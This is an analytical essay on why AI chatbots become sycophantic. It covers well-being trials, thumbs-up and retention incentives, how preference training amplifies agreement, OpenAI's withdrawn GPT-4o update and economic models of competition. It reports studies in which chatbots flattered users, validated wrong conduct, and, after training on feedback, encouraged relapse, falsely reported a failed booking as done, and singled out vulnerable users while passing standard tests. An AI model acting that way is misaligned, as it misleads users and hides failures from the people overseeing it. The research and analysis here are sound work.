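Growing demand for something is no cause for concern if it makes people's lives better. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions left people feeling 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale than reserved ones did, but this small immediate benefit faded over the month. After four weeks, the two groups did not differ in emotional health (difference of 0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or in loneliness and social connection. People who had discussed emotional topics during the month had very slightly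 worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British participants talk with GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Those who discussed personal problems felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but neither better nor worse at the follow-up.

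Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of people who followed tips about hobbies. People ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better right after their conversations, but its effect on their emotional well-being was no different from that of the other chatbots.

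These results are consistent, but most come from comparing one kind of AI conversation with another. They suggest that confiding in a chatbot does no more for well-being than chatting to it about politics or gardening. They don't show how people would have felt without a chatbot, or if they had talked to a friend instead. General questionnaires may also fail to measure the benefit people wanted. For example, someone who takes good advice and saves a friendship might score the same on a depression scale as before.

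*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) is more encouraging. This randomised trial of Flourish, an app built to give science-based support, reports benefits for well-being over a semester. But its designers set out to improve well-being, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots that agree with their users.

*Living with AI Companions* found that people who kept using AI for companionship later had lower well-being, and linked this to their spending less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found no change in time spent with others. Committed companion users may differ from people paid to chat for three weeks, and people already withdrawing from others may be more likely to seek an AI companion.

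*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton thesis, analysed 36,027 conversational turns from 52 users of the companion app Replika. It found no link between how much users liked the chatbot and changes in their well-being. A sample of 52 is too small to detect a correlation weaker than about .27, so a modest link in either direction could still exist. Conversation features associated with liking the chatbot included emotional distress and negative self-talk. People may therefore value a chatbot most when they are unhappy, so their liking it is weak evidence that it makes them happier.

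### Comfort for its own sake

Like a hot bath, a chatbot can be worth using for the comfort it gives at the time. If someone feels awful after cancelling on a friend and a chatbot makes the evening more bearable, they have benefited, even if a survey three weeks later finds no improvement in their mental health. This argument is strongest for people who have nobody else to turn to. Shi and colleagues note that people who use AI for emotional support often lack access to human support, so the chatbot may not be replacing anyone.

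The economics of addiction offers a further defence. In Becker and Murphy's model, people foresee how today's use will affect tomorrow's wishes and choose accordingly, so a habit can be part of a sensible plan. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* explains that, under this model, governments should regulate an addictive good only because of the harm it does to others. Confiding in AI could cause such harm too. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people whose chatbot took their side were less willing to apologise, and a friend who is owed an apology bears part of the harm.

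But people may not foresee the habit. Makris, writing about addictive goods in general, points out that consumers often don't fully know how addictive a good will be for them. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance tonight is unlikely to wonder whether their friends will seem a little less understanding next month. The argument from comfort is therefore stronger for occasional use than for daily use, where small unforeseen harms can add up.

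Comfort may also make advice more effective. In *Managing Anger*, a study hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, Li and Shih asked 1,208 American employees to recall an incident at work that had angered them and discuss it with an expert in managing emotions. The expert was always GPT-4o, but half the participants thought it was a woman called Emily Carter. It encouraged everyone to see the incident differently, for example by considering that a rude colleague might have personal problems. In half the conversations, it also acknowledged the person's feelings, called them legitimate and claimed to share them.

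| Supposed expert and style | Rated success at calming anger (1–7) | Fall in anger (points) | Wish to continue (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, neutral | 3.44 | 0.92 | 2.89 |
| AI, validating | 3.82 | 1.18 | 3.14 |
| Human, neutral | 4.03 | 1.24 | 3.22 |
| Human, validating | 4.30 | 1.49 | 3.43 |

Validation made the AI's advice seem more successful and reduced anger by a further 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. That brought the AI roughly level with a supposed human who didn't validate, but a supposed human who did validate still did better. The effects are small, and Li and Shih measured them immediately after the conversation. They also had no comparison group without a conversation, so some of the fall in anger may have come from writing about the incident or from the passing of time.

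In this study, validation made the advice work better but did not clearly increase people's wish to continue with the AI, since the difference of 0.25 points could be chance. The chatbot accepted that the person was angry while asking them to consider the colleague's side, so it could comfort them without agreeing that they were right. The validating version was also more emotional in tone, and some of its effect may have come from warmth rather than validation.

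### Perry's defence of friction

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues against judging chatbots by how pleasant they are. *In defense of social friction* (2026), her essay in *Science*, defends the disagreements and awkward moments people have with each other, and warns that sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviour. When someone cancels on a friend with an hour's notice, the friend's annoyance is unpleasant, but they can learn from it that they should have given more notice. If a chatbot persuades them that the friend is overreacting, they don't learn this and may do it again.

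Perry told Scientific American that people see more of these subtle flattering comments the more they work with a chatbot, and that they feel good. The comments can also be hard to recognise. In a test case described by Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The AI replied that the behaviour was unconventional but seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

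Myra Cheng, who led the research on apologies, worries that such easy ways of avoiding friction will weaken people's social skills. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that habits from talking to AI could carry over into conversations with people. Someone used to a chatbot that answers at once and never takes offence might become more demanding with friends, or less careful about their feelings. Gu and colleagues call this norm leakage and offer it as a proposal, with only early evidence of short-term effects.

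The three-week trial gives this worry limited support. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot were somewhat less satisfied with their social lives, but they were no less willing than the neutral group to accept that they might be wrong. They also spent as much time with people, so they were still meeting others who could disagree with them. Three weeks may be too short for social skills to weaken, and a questionnaire may not detect it if they do.

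Friction isn't always instructive, either. A friend can be unfair. People judged the autistic user in Eom and Renner's interviews for oversharing, and that user may have learned mainly to say less. Perry's argument applies best when the other person has a legitimate complaint and the user would have heard it without the chatbot. To test it, researchers could recruit pairs of friends and give one friend in each pair a sycophantic or neutral chatbot for several months. They could then ask the other friend how the pair's disagreements went, since that friend would notice a missing apology even if the chatbot user didn't.

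## How do retention and ratings reward agreement?

A company that runs a chatbot decides what the next version should be like partly by looking at whether users clicked the thumbs-up button under an answer and whether they came back the next day. If people like agreement even slightly, both measures will favor it. The company can't see what users did after the conversation, such as whether they ever apologized to a friend.

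### From one click to a new model

Suppose the person who cancelled on a friend asks ChatGPT whether they were wrong, reads that anyone would have done the same, and clicks thumbs-up. The next evening they return to ask what the friend's curt reply means. The company logs both the click and the return visit, which can affect the product in different ways.

The click can be used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals that the company uses to score answers during training, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. If thumbs-up clicks are among them, this person's click makes a later model slightly more likely to tell somebody else that anyone would have done the same.

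A user's visit can affect which version the company releases. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users, leaves other users with the old one, and compares the two groups. OpenAI compares the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. One common measure of use is retention, the share of users who come back after a given period. Another is daily or weekly active users, the number of people who use the product at least once in a day or week.

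A company can increase its daily active users without attracting anyone new. If 100 people each use a chatbot two days a week, it has about 29 users on an average day. If each of them uses it on one extra day every ten weeks, for example to talk about a quarrel, the average rises by 5%, to 30.

### What one percentage point is worth

If a chatbot retains 90% of its users each month and a more agreeable version retains 91%, then after a year the current version still has 28.2% of its original users (0.90¹²) and the agreeable one has 32.2% (0.91¹²), which is 14% more. For every million original users, that is about 40,000 extra people. If a million new people sign up every month, the total eventually levels off at 1 million / (1 − r), where r is monthly retention. The total is 10 million users at 90% retention and 11.1 million at 91%.

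A large company can easily detect a difference this small. An A/B test with about 13,500 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 90% to 91%. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point with the same probability would take about 1.4 million people per group, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. So a preference for agreement too weak to show up in a psychology experiment could still determine which version a company launches.

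The same sensitivity would also discourage flattery that people dislike. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were, if anything, slightly less willing to reuse a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. If that holds over months of real use, a company that watches retention closely would probably make its chatbot less sycophantic than a company that ignores retention would.

But a retention figure leaves out much of what matters after a quarrel:

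- **The friend who got no apology.** Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to make amends after a chatbot took their side, and the friend's disappointment doesn't appear in the user's record.
- **Regret.** Someone can wish they had never taken the chatbot's advice about their friend and still open it on Monday for help with a spreadsheet.
- **Advice that proved wrong.** If the friend stops replying, the user may come back to ask why, and the company counts another visit. If the two make up over coffee, there may be nothing left to ask.

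### How strongly do raters favour agreement?

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then estimated how much each feature mattered:

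P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature than answer B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is a feature's weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. So if two answers were otherwise equal, raters would pick the one that agreed with the user at most about 56% of the time.

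Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checking how often the preferred answer in three datasets was more agreeable than the rejected one. They used an AI grader that matched human labels about 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
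| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference is weak, and it is harmless in the cases where the user was right.

For personal questions, the overall figures matter less than the results for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, which is roughly the kind of claim someone makes by insisting that a thoughtless cancellation was fine. When users made such claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but by only 3.4 points among the paid workers. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points.

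Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference may come from what each group was doing. Chatbot Arena voters chose the answer they personally liked, often to a question of their own, while Community Alignment annotators may have treated the task more as a judgment about values. If so, thumbs-up clicks should be more biased towards agreement than paid ratings are, because the people clicking are rating answers about their own quarrels. The comparison is imperfect because the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different AI models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better written.

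### How training magnifies a slight preference

If raters prefer the agreeable answer 56% of the time, training doesn't necessarily produce a chatbot that agrees 56% of the time. Developers train a model to score as highly as possible, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

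e^(d/β)

where d is the difference between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. A 56% preference corresponds to d = 0.24. Suppose the model was equally likely to give either answer before training. With β = 1, it gives the agreeable answer 56% of the time, just like the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold and it gives that answer 92% of the time. The raters leaned slightly towards agreement, and the chatbot now agrees almost every time.

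An answer that agrees with the user can be expected to score higher only when the answers are otherwise equally good. A clearer or more truthful answer can still outscore it, which may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the model that scored answers for Anthropic's Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's false belief above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the most convincing false beliefs, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

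Claude 2 became more inclined to praise arguments that users said they liked, and to repeat users' mistakes, as its training went on. But it was already sycophantic before this stage of training, and some kinds of sycophancy declined when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Raters' preferences are therefore one cause among several, at least for models of that period.

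More recent work has found causes of excessive agreement that don't depend on people liking it. Developers often use an AI model instead of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one grade answers on qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small model on those grades. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with less emphasis on those qualities. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, adding an average of 7 points across 14 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model used to generate preference data can also pass on its tendency to give way to users, even if the data is neutral. An increase in a chatbot's agreeableness therefore doesn't prove that users asked for it.

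### Training on users' own clicks

Companies have good reasons to train on users' clicks, which are free and come from the people they want to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this kind of training could do to a model. They took a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another AI model that played the users.

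In one set of conversations, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as going back to drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them to give in. In another set, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, because users rated it before finding out that it hadn't. Similarly, someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend rates the answer before finding out how the friend will react.

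Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The chatbot learned to identify these users by their background and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible answers. This would be hard for a company to notice, since a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with the vulnerable 2%. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy, and adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped only partly.

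The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. Williams and colleagues say their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, and they made the 2% easy to spot by describing them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't describe themselves that way, but a chatbot that remembers months of their conversations might be able to infer these traits.

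### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest public case of ratings and return visits favouring a sycophantic model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that of the many versions OpenAI had prepared, one that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

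The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated terms. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. So the company had to weigh the doubts of a few experienced testers against figures from real users, and it released HH based on the figures.

Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then withdrew the update.

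OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and not enough to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, it said the update had combined a new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, with changes to memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a firmer conclusion inside the company, that it had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

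People may have come back more often because HH flattered them, but the A/B test can't establish this because it compared whole versions. HH also had changes to its memory and was meant to be better at science and coding, and any of these could have brought people back. To isolate the effect of flattery, OpenAI would have needed an otherwise identical version of HH without the new reward signal. Conlon and Schwardmann isolated this effect, but only in short conversations.

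The complaints don't settle it either, because the people who complained may have had different tastes from those in the test. Some people in the test may also have enjoyed the praise for a few days but would have tired of it by June. In either case, OpenAI's measures couldn't distinguish a better chatbot from a more flattering one.

Withdrawing HH didn't remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT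 caused a crisis, but some of these people had returned daily and talked for hours, so anyone judging satisfaction by retention would have counted them as satisfied.

MIT Media Lab, which ran the 28-day ChatGPT trial with OpenAI, reports that people who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more. Still, a company can't assume that the people who use its product most are the ones it helps most.

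### When people keep going but wish they hadn't

A company might mistake heavy use for a sign that users want more, even if it cared only about their happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

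Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's preferences count. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the model could also apply to a chatbot's replies. After each reply, there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries on without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to continue. Each reply is worth v to the reflective side until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each reply also takes up time that would be worth W if spent on something else.

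If the person wants n replies on average, the impulsive side will add p/(1 − p) unwanted ones. The average visit is then worth

n(v − W) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table works this out for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Version of the chatbot | Wanted replies | p | Unwanted replies | Length of visit | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More useful | 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
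| More tempting | 5 | 2/3 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More tempting still | 5 | 3/4 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

Making the chatbot more useful lengthens the visit from six replies to seven, and so does making it more tempting. The first change makes the user better off and the second makes them worse off, but an A/B test that counts replies shows the same gain for both. The most tempting version produces the longest visits, but they aren't worth making, so the user's reflective side stops opening the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why a platform's heaviest users sometimes quit overnight.

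Chatbot users have to type something before each new reply, which gives the reflective side more chances to stop than an endless feed does. But a chatbot can make it easier to continue by ending each reply with an offer, such as to draft a message to the friend, so that the user only has to type "yes". HH's tendency to keep conversations going would have raised p in this way.

In the model, retention reflects what users value better than time spent does. A user's reflective side decides whether to visit, so someone who keeps coming back presumably thinks the visits are worthwhile. An OpenAI spokesperson made much the same argument to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them.

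That seems right when someone wants help with a spreadsheet formula. It's less convincing for a private worry, because people may open the app at two in the morning without much reflection. The model also assumes that users know what an average visit is worth to them, but someone who hears that they were right to cancel on a friend may never learn otherwise. The friend's feelings count in the model only as far as the user cares about them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people came to want an AI more while liking it less, and their return visits would also look like approval.

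### Who pays for a return visit

How much a return visit is worth to a company depends on how the company makes money. Someone on ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan pays the same whether they open it on ten days a month or on thirty, and every extra conversation adds to OpenAI's computing bill. OpenAI's revenue from them depends on whether they renew. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $200. At 91%, it's 11.1 months and $222. Subscriptions therefore reward a company for making a product people want to keep, but not for getting them to spend more time on it.

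That can still favour agreement. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying subscribers, attachment to an agreeable model became a reason to subscribe.

Advertising also makes it matter how often people visit, because thirty visits offer about three times as many chances to show an advert as ten. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the United States, in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, its cheapest subscription. It said it would keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, and that it did not optimise for time spent. Someone who confides in ChatGPT about a bad evening might therefore see no adverts in that conversation. But if confiding in it makes them more likely to ask it about running shoes the next day, OpenAI can still earn money by showing them an advert then.

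Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep adverts out of Claude, partly because they would give the company a reason to increase how long and how often people use it. But free users of any chatbot might later subscribe, so a company without adverts still has some reason to want them back.

### What the companies have promised

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would test models for sycophancy before release, give more weight to testers' judgment, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. In August 2025 it added that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people did what they came to do. GPT-5, which it released that month, was less validating.

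The promise about time spent doesn't cover return visits. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can reach such a goal honestly, for instance by making its chatbot faster or better at finding things, but its staff will be tracking the same kind of figure that made HH look like the best version.

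OpenAI's most detailed commitment is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values behind the revision, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most. The model should consider how the user might respond if shown consequences they overlooked or given a chance to think again, but it should not decide for the user what they really want.

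This is close to asking ChatGPT to serve the reflective side in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. After the cancelled evening, ChatGPT might mention that the friend had probably already set off, then let the user decide whether to apologise. Under another rule, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it.

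Mowshowitz thinks the Spec is solid overall but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. "Was I wrong?" is often a hard case because the model has to estimate how much of the story is missing. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

To find out how well they do, it published a set of tests in March 2026, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Tests like these have an important advantage over thumbs-up clicks because a model can pass them with an answer the user didn't enjoy. They can still go wrong if the graders score agreement as kindness, as the AI graders did when Bhattacharjee and colleagues instructed them to reward supportiveness.

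### What else a company could measure

The simplest change would be for a company to stop collecting ratings within seconds and instead ask three weeks later, "Looking back, was this advice good?" By then the user would know whether the friend had calmed down. Researchers already do this on a small scale, as in Luettgau and colleagues' follow-up survey.

The main difficulty is that people who are unhappy with the advice are less likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose 1,000 people get advice about a quarrel, and it turns out well for 600 and badly for 400. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second answer, the company hears from 180 satisfied people and 40 dissatisfied ones. It would conclude that the advice worked 82% of the time rather than 60%. A company could reduce this problem by paying a small random sample to answer, including people who had stopped using the product.

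Later ratings also depend on what the user has learned since. Someone who never apologised and lost touch with the friend may decide that the friend was oversensitive, and still rate the advice highly. It would be better to ask what happened, such as whether the user apologised and whether the two are speaking. The answers are less flattering to the chatbot and harder to reinterpret, but the company would be asking about people who never agreed to take part. Many users would also reasonably find a message about last month's quarrel intrusive, so the company should ask only those who agreed in advance.

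Friends reconcile or don't for many reasons, so one person's answer is weak evidence of an AI's effect. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the AI would roughly balance those reasons across the groups. A company already runs A/B tests, so it could compare the share of quarrels that ended in reconciliation under each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 63%, it would need answers from about 4,100 people per group. If one in ten replied, it would have to ask 41,000 people per group, which is a lot for a university but very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

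A faster method would be to show people the other side before they rate an answer. The chatbot tells the user that cancelling was fine, describes how the evening probably looked to the friend, and then asks for a rating. If agreeable answers then get much lower ratings, the company knows that the original thumbs-up depended on what the answer left out. This costs almost nothing, and nobody has to remember a quarrel from three weeks ago. However, the chatbot may describe the friend's side badly.

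Developers could also improve the ratings they collect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting a more representative range of raters and balancing the data so that it includes enough cases where the user is wrong and the better answer corrects them. Their results from Community Alignment suggest this could work, since its annotators hardly favoured agreement. Developers could still use thumbs-down clicks to find answers that went wrong, while giving less weight to thumbs-up clicks on personal questions.

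Any of these measures would soon become unreliable if a company trained its models to maximise it. A chatbot rewarded whenever two friends make up might learn to tell everyone to apologise, including people whose friends treat them badly. Williams and colleagues expect that models could game any kind of feedback in this way. A company would do better to keep its follow-up surveys out of training, use them only to check a finished model before release, and stop the launch if the results are poor, even when return rates favour going ahead.

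## Does competition make AI systems more agreeable?

Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's verdict on a quarrel can ask Claude or Gemini the same question. Competition usually pushes companies to give customers what they want, so if people want agreement, rival companies might supply more and more of it. Economists who studied a similar problem in newspapers twenty years ago found that the effect of competition depends on why people prefer a source that agrees with them.

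### Newspapers and their readers

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers like news that fits their beliefs but dislike blatant distortion. A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false by leaving things out. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can report that it has reached 6.3% and that fears of a recession are growing, while another can report that it edged up by just 0.2 points and that a recovery is in sight.

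In a simplified version of their model, a reader wants the report r that minimises

a(r − t)² + b(r − p)²

The best report is a weighted average of the evidence and the reader's belief, (at + bp)/(a + b), where t is what the evidence shows and p is what the reader believes. The weights a and b are how much the reader minds distortion and contradiction, respectively.

Suppose 0 means cancelling on the friend was clearly wrong and 10 means it was clearly fine. The evidence supports 0, the person believes 10, and they mind distortion three times as much as contradiction (a = 3, b = 1). They would most like to hear 2.5, which gives a total displeasure of 75, compared with 100 for the plain truth and 300 for complete agreement. As in the theory of pleasant beliefs, the person wants some flattery, but only a limited amount.

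If all readers think alike, a newspaper with no rivals prints 2.5, because readers will pay most for that. A second newspaper can compete only on price, since readers would like a more accurate or more flattering report less. Both papers end up printing 2.5, and the price falls until neither makes a profit. Adding more newspapers changes nothing, so competition makes slanted news cheaper without changing the slant.

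The result changes when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the truth is 0, and each reader prefers a report a quarter of the way from the truth to their own belief. A single newspaper aims at the middle and prints 0. Mullainathan and Shleifer calculate that two competing newspapers would target beliefs of −15 and 15, one and a half times as far out as the most extreme readers, and so print −3.75 and 3.75. Even a reader at 10 would prefer 2.5. The papers move this far apart to avoid a price war, because readers who strongly dislike the other paper won't switch to save a little money.

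In this case competition increases slant, but it also lets someone who reads both newspapers piece together the whole story, because each prints the facts the other left out.

### A separate edition for every user

A newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, who has often just revealed what they hope to hear. If chatbots gave each of these readers the slant they liked best, the reader at 10 would get a slant of 2.5 and the reader at −4 would get −1. The average slant would be 1.25, less than the two newspapers' 3.75 but more than the single newspaper's zero.

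Cross-checking would then stop working. Two chatbots that both slant their answers towards the user leave out the same facts, such as how long the friend had spent cooking, so a person who consults both may take the second answer as confirmation of the first.

Chatbots select facts that support the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their ordinary chatbot pairs of opening messages that described the same decision but leaned in opposite directions. The chatbot was about 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration supported the stated leaning.

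It's less clear how finely chatbots tailor their answers to individuals. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, user profiles increased inappropriate agreement, but so did earlier conversations that belonged to a different person. Long analytical text with nothing personal in it slightly reduced it. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from personal conversation in general rather than from knowledge of what a particular user wants to hear.

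### When rivals' biases cancel out

Competition can also serve users well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 5 to a patient and drug B is worth 6. Company A's system acts as if the values were 7 and 4, and company B's as if they were 3 and 8. Neither system is trustworthy, but averaging their values for each drug gives exactly the right answer, because each system overrates its own company's drug and underrates the other by the same amount.

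The doctor tries both systems and keeps the one that leads to better decisions. A company whose system hides too much loses the doctor and any influence over what she prescribes. Collina and colleagues prove that under these conditions the doctor does about as well as she would with an unbiased system.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many users who want different things. If companies can tailor their systems to each user, competition protects every user separately. But if they have to offer everyone the same system, competition may protect nobody, because a company might withhold information from all its users to keep a few of them from acting on it.

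This is nearly the opposite of the worry about personal slant, and the disagreement stems from two assumptions. The proofs assume that users pick the system that leads to the best decisions. That is plausible for a doctor who sees how her patients do, but much less plausible for someone who asks whether they were wrong to cancel and may never find out.

The proofs also require that the companies' biases offset each other. Drug companies' biases can offset because they want to sell different drugs, but AI companies all want users to come back. If every company gains from agreeing with users, averaging their aims doesn't remove that bias. Collina and colleagues checked their condition against opinion surveys and found that mixtures of AI models came close to the views of most demographic groups, but that test didn't cover the companies' shared interest in return visits.

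### Agreement without pleasure

Sources can also have reason to agree with people even when those people only want the truth. People who can't check an adviser's answers tend to treat agreement as a sign of competence. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) show in *Media Bias and Reputation* how this leads news sources to slant their reports.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that cancelling was fine. An excellent chatbot is always right, and a mediocre one is right 80% of the time. If both answer honestly, the excellent one says "fine" 70% of the time and the mediocre one 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A user who initially thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be either kind should put the chance that it is excellent at 53% after hearing "fine" and 44% after hearing "you were wrong". The maker of a mediocre chatbot can therefore improve the chatbot's reputation by having it say "fine" even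 when the evidence points the other way. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this can leave everyone worse off, including the source of the information.

On this theory, sources should slant less when the truth soon comes out, because a false report would then damage their reputation. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that bias in weather reports tends to be small, and that local sports columnists don't favour the home team too much when they predict results. Competition should also reduce slant, since a rival's report can expose a false one. In the run-up to the 2000 American presidential election, television news treated George W. Bush and Al Gore more evenly in markets with more competition. This is a correlation, and the markets may differ in other ways, but it is the opposite of what Mullainathan and Shleifer's model would suggest for a subject on which readers disagree.

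When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, the truth rarely comes out, and a rival chatbot can expose a bad answer only if the user consults it and it answers honestly. A user who asks about code can run the program to see whether it works. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory therefore predicts that competition will do more to keep chatbots honest about code than about quarrels.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that employees agree with their bosses because of how bosses judge their work. As the blog post *Why Yes Men* summarises the argument, a boss makes a rough estimate of some number and pays an employee to make a better one. If nobody will learn the true figure, the boss can only judge the employee's estimate by comparing it with their own. An employee who finds that a project will take 20 weeks, and suspects that the boss expects 10, has a reason to report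 something closer to 10, so the boss pays for an estimate that partly repeats their own.

Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up this kind of incentive pay so that its employees stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty.

People who rate chatbot answers are in much the same position as Prendergast's boss. A rater who reads two answers to "Was I wrong?" usually has only their own opinion to compare them with. If every company trains on such ratings, their chatbots will all lean toward agreement, however many companies compete.

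### When users check only the surprising answers

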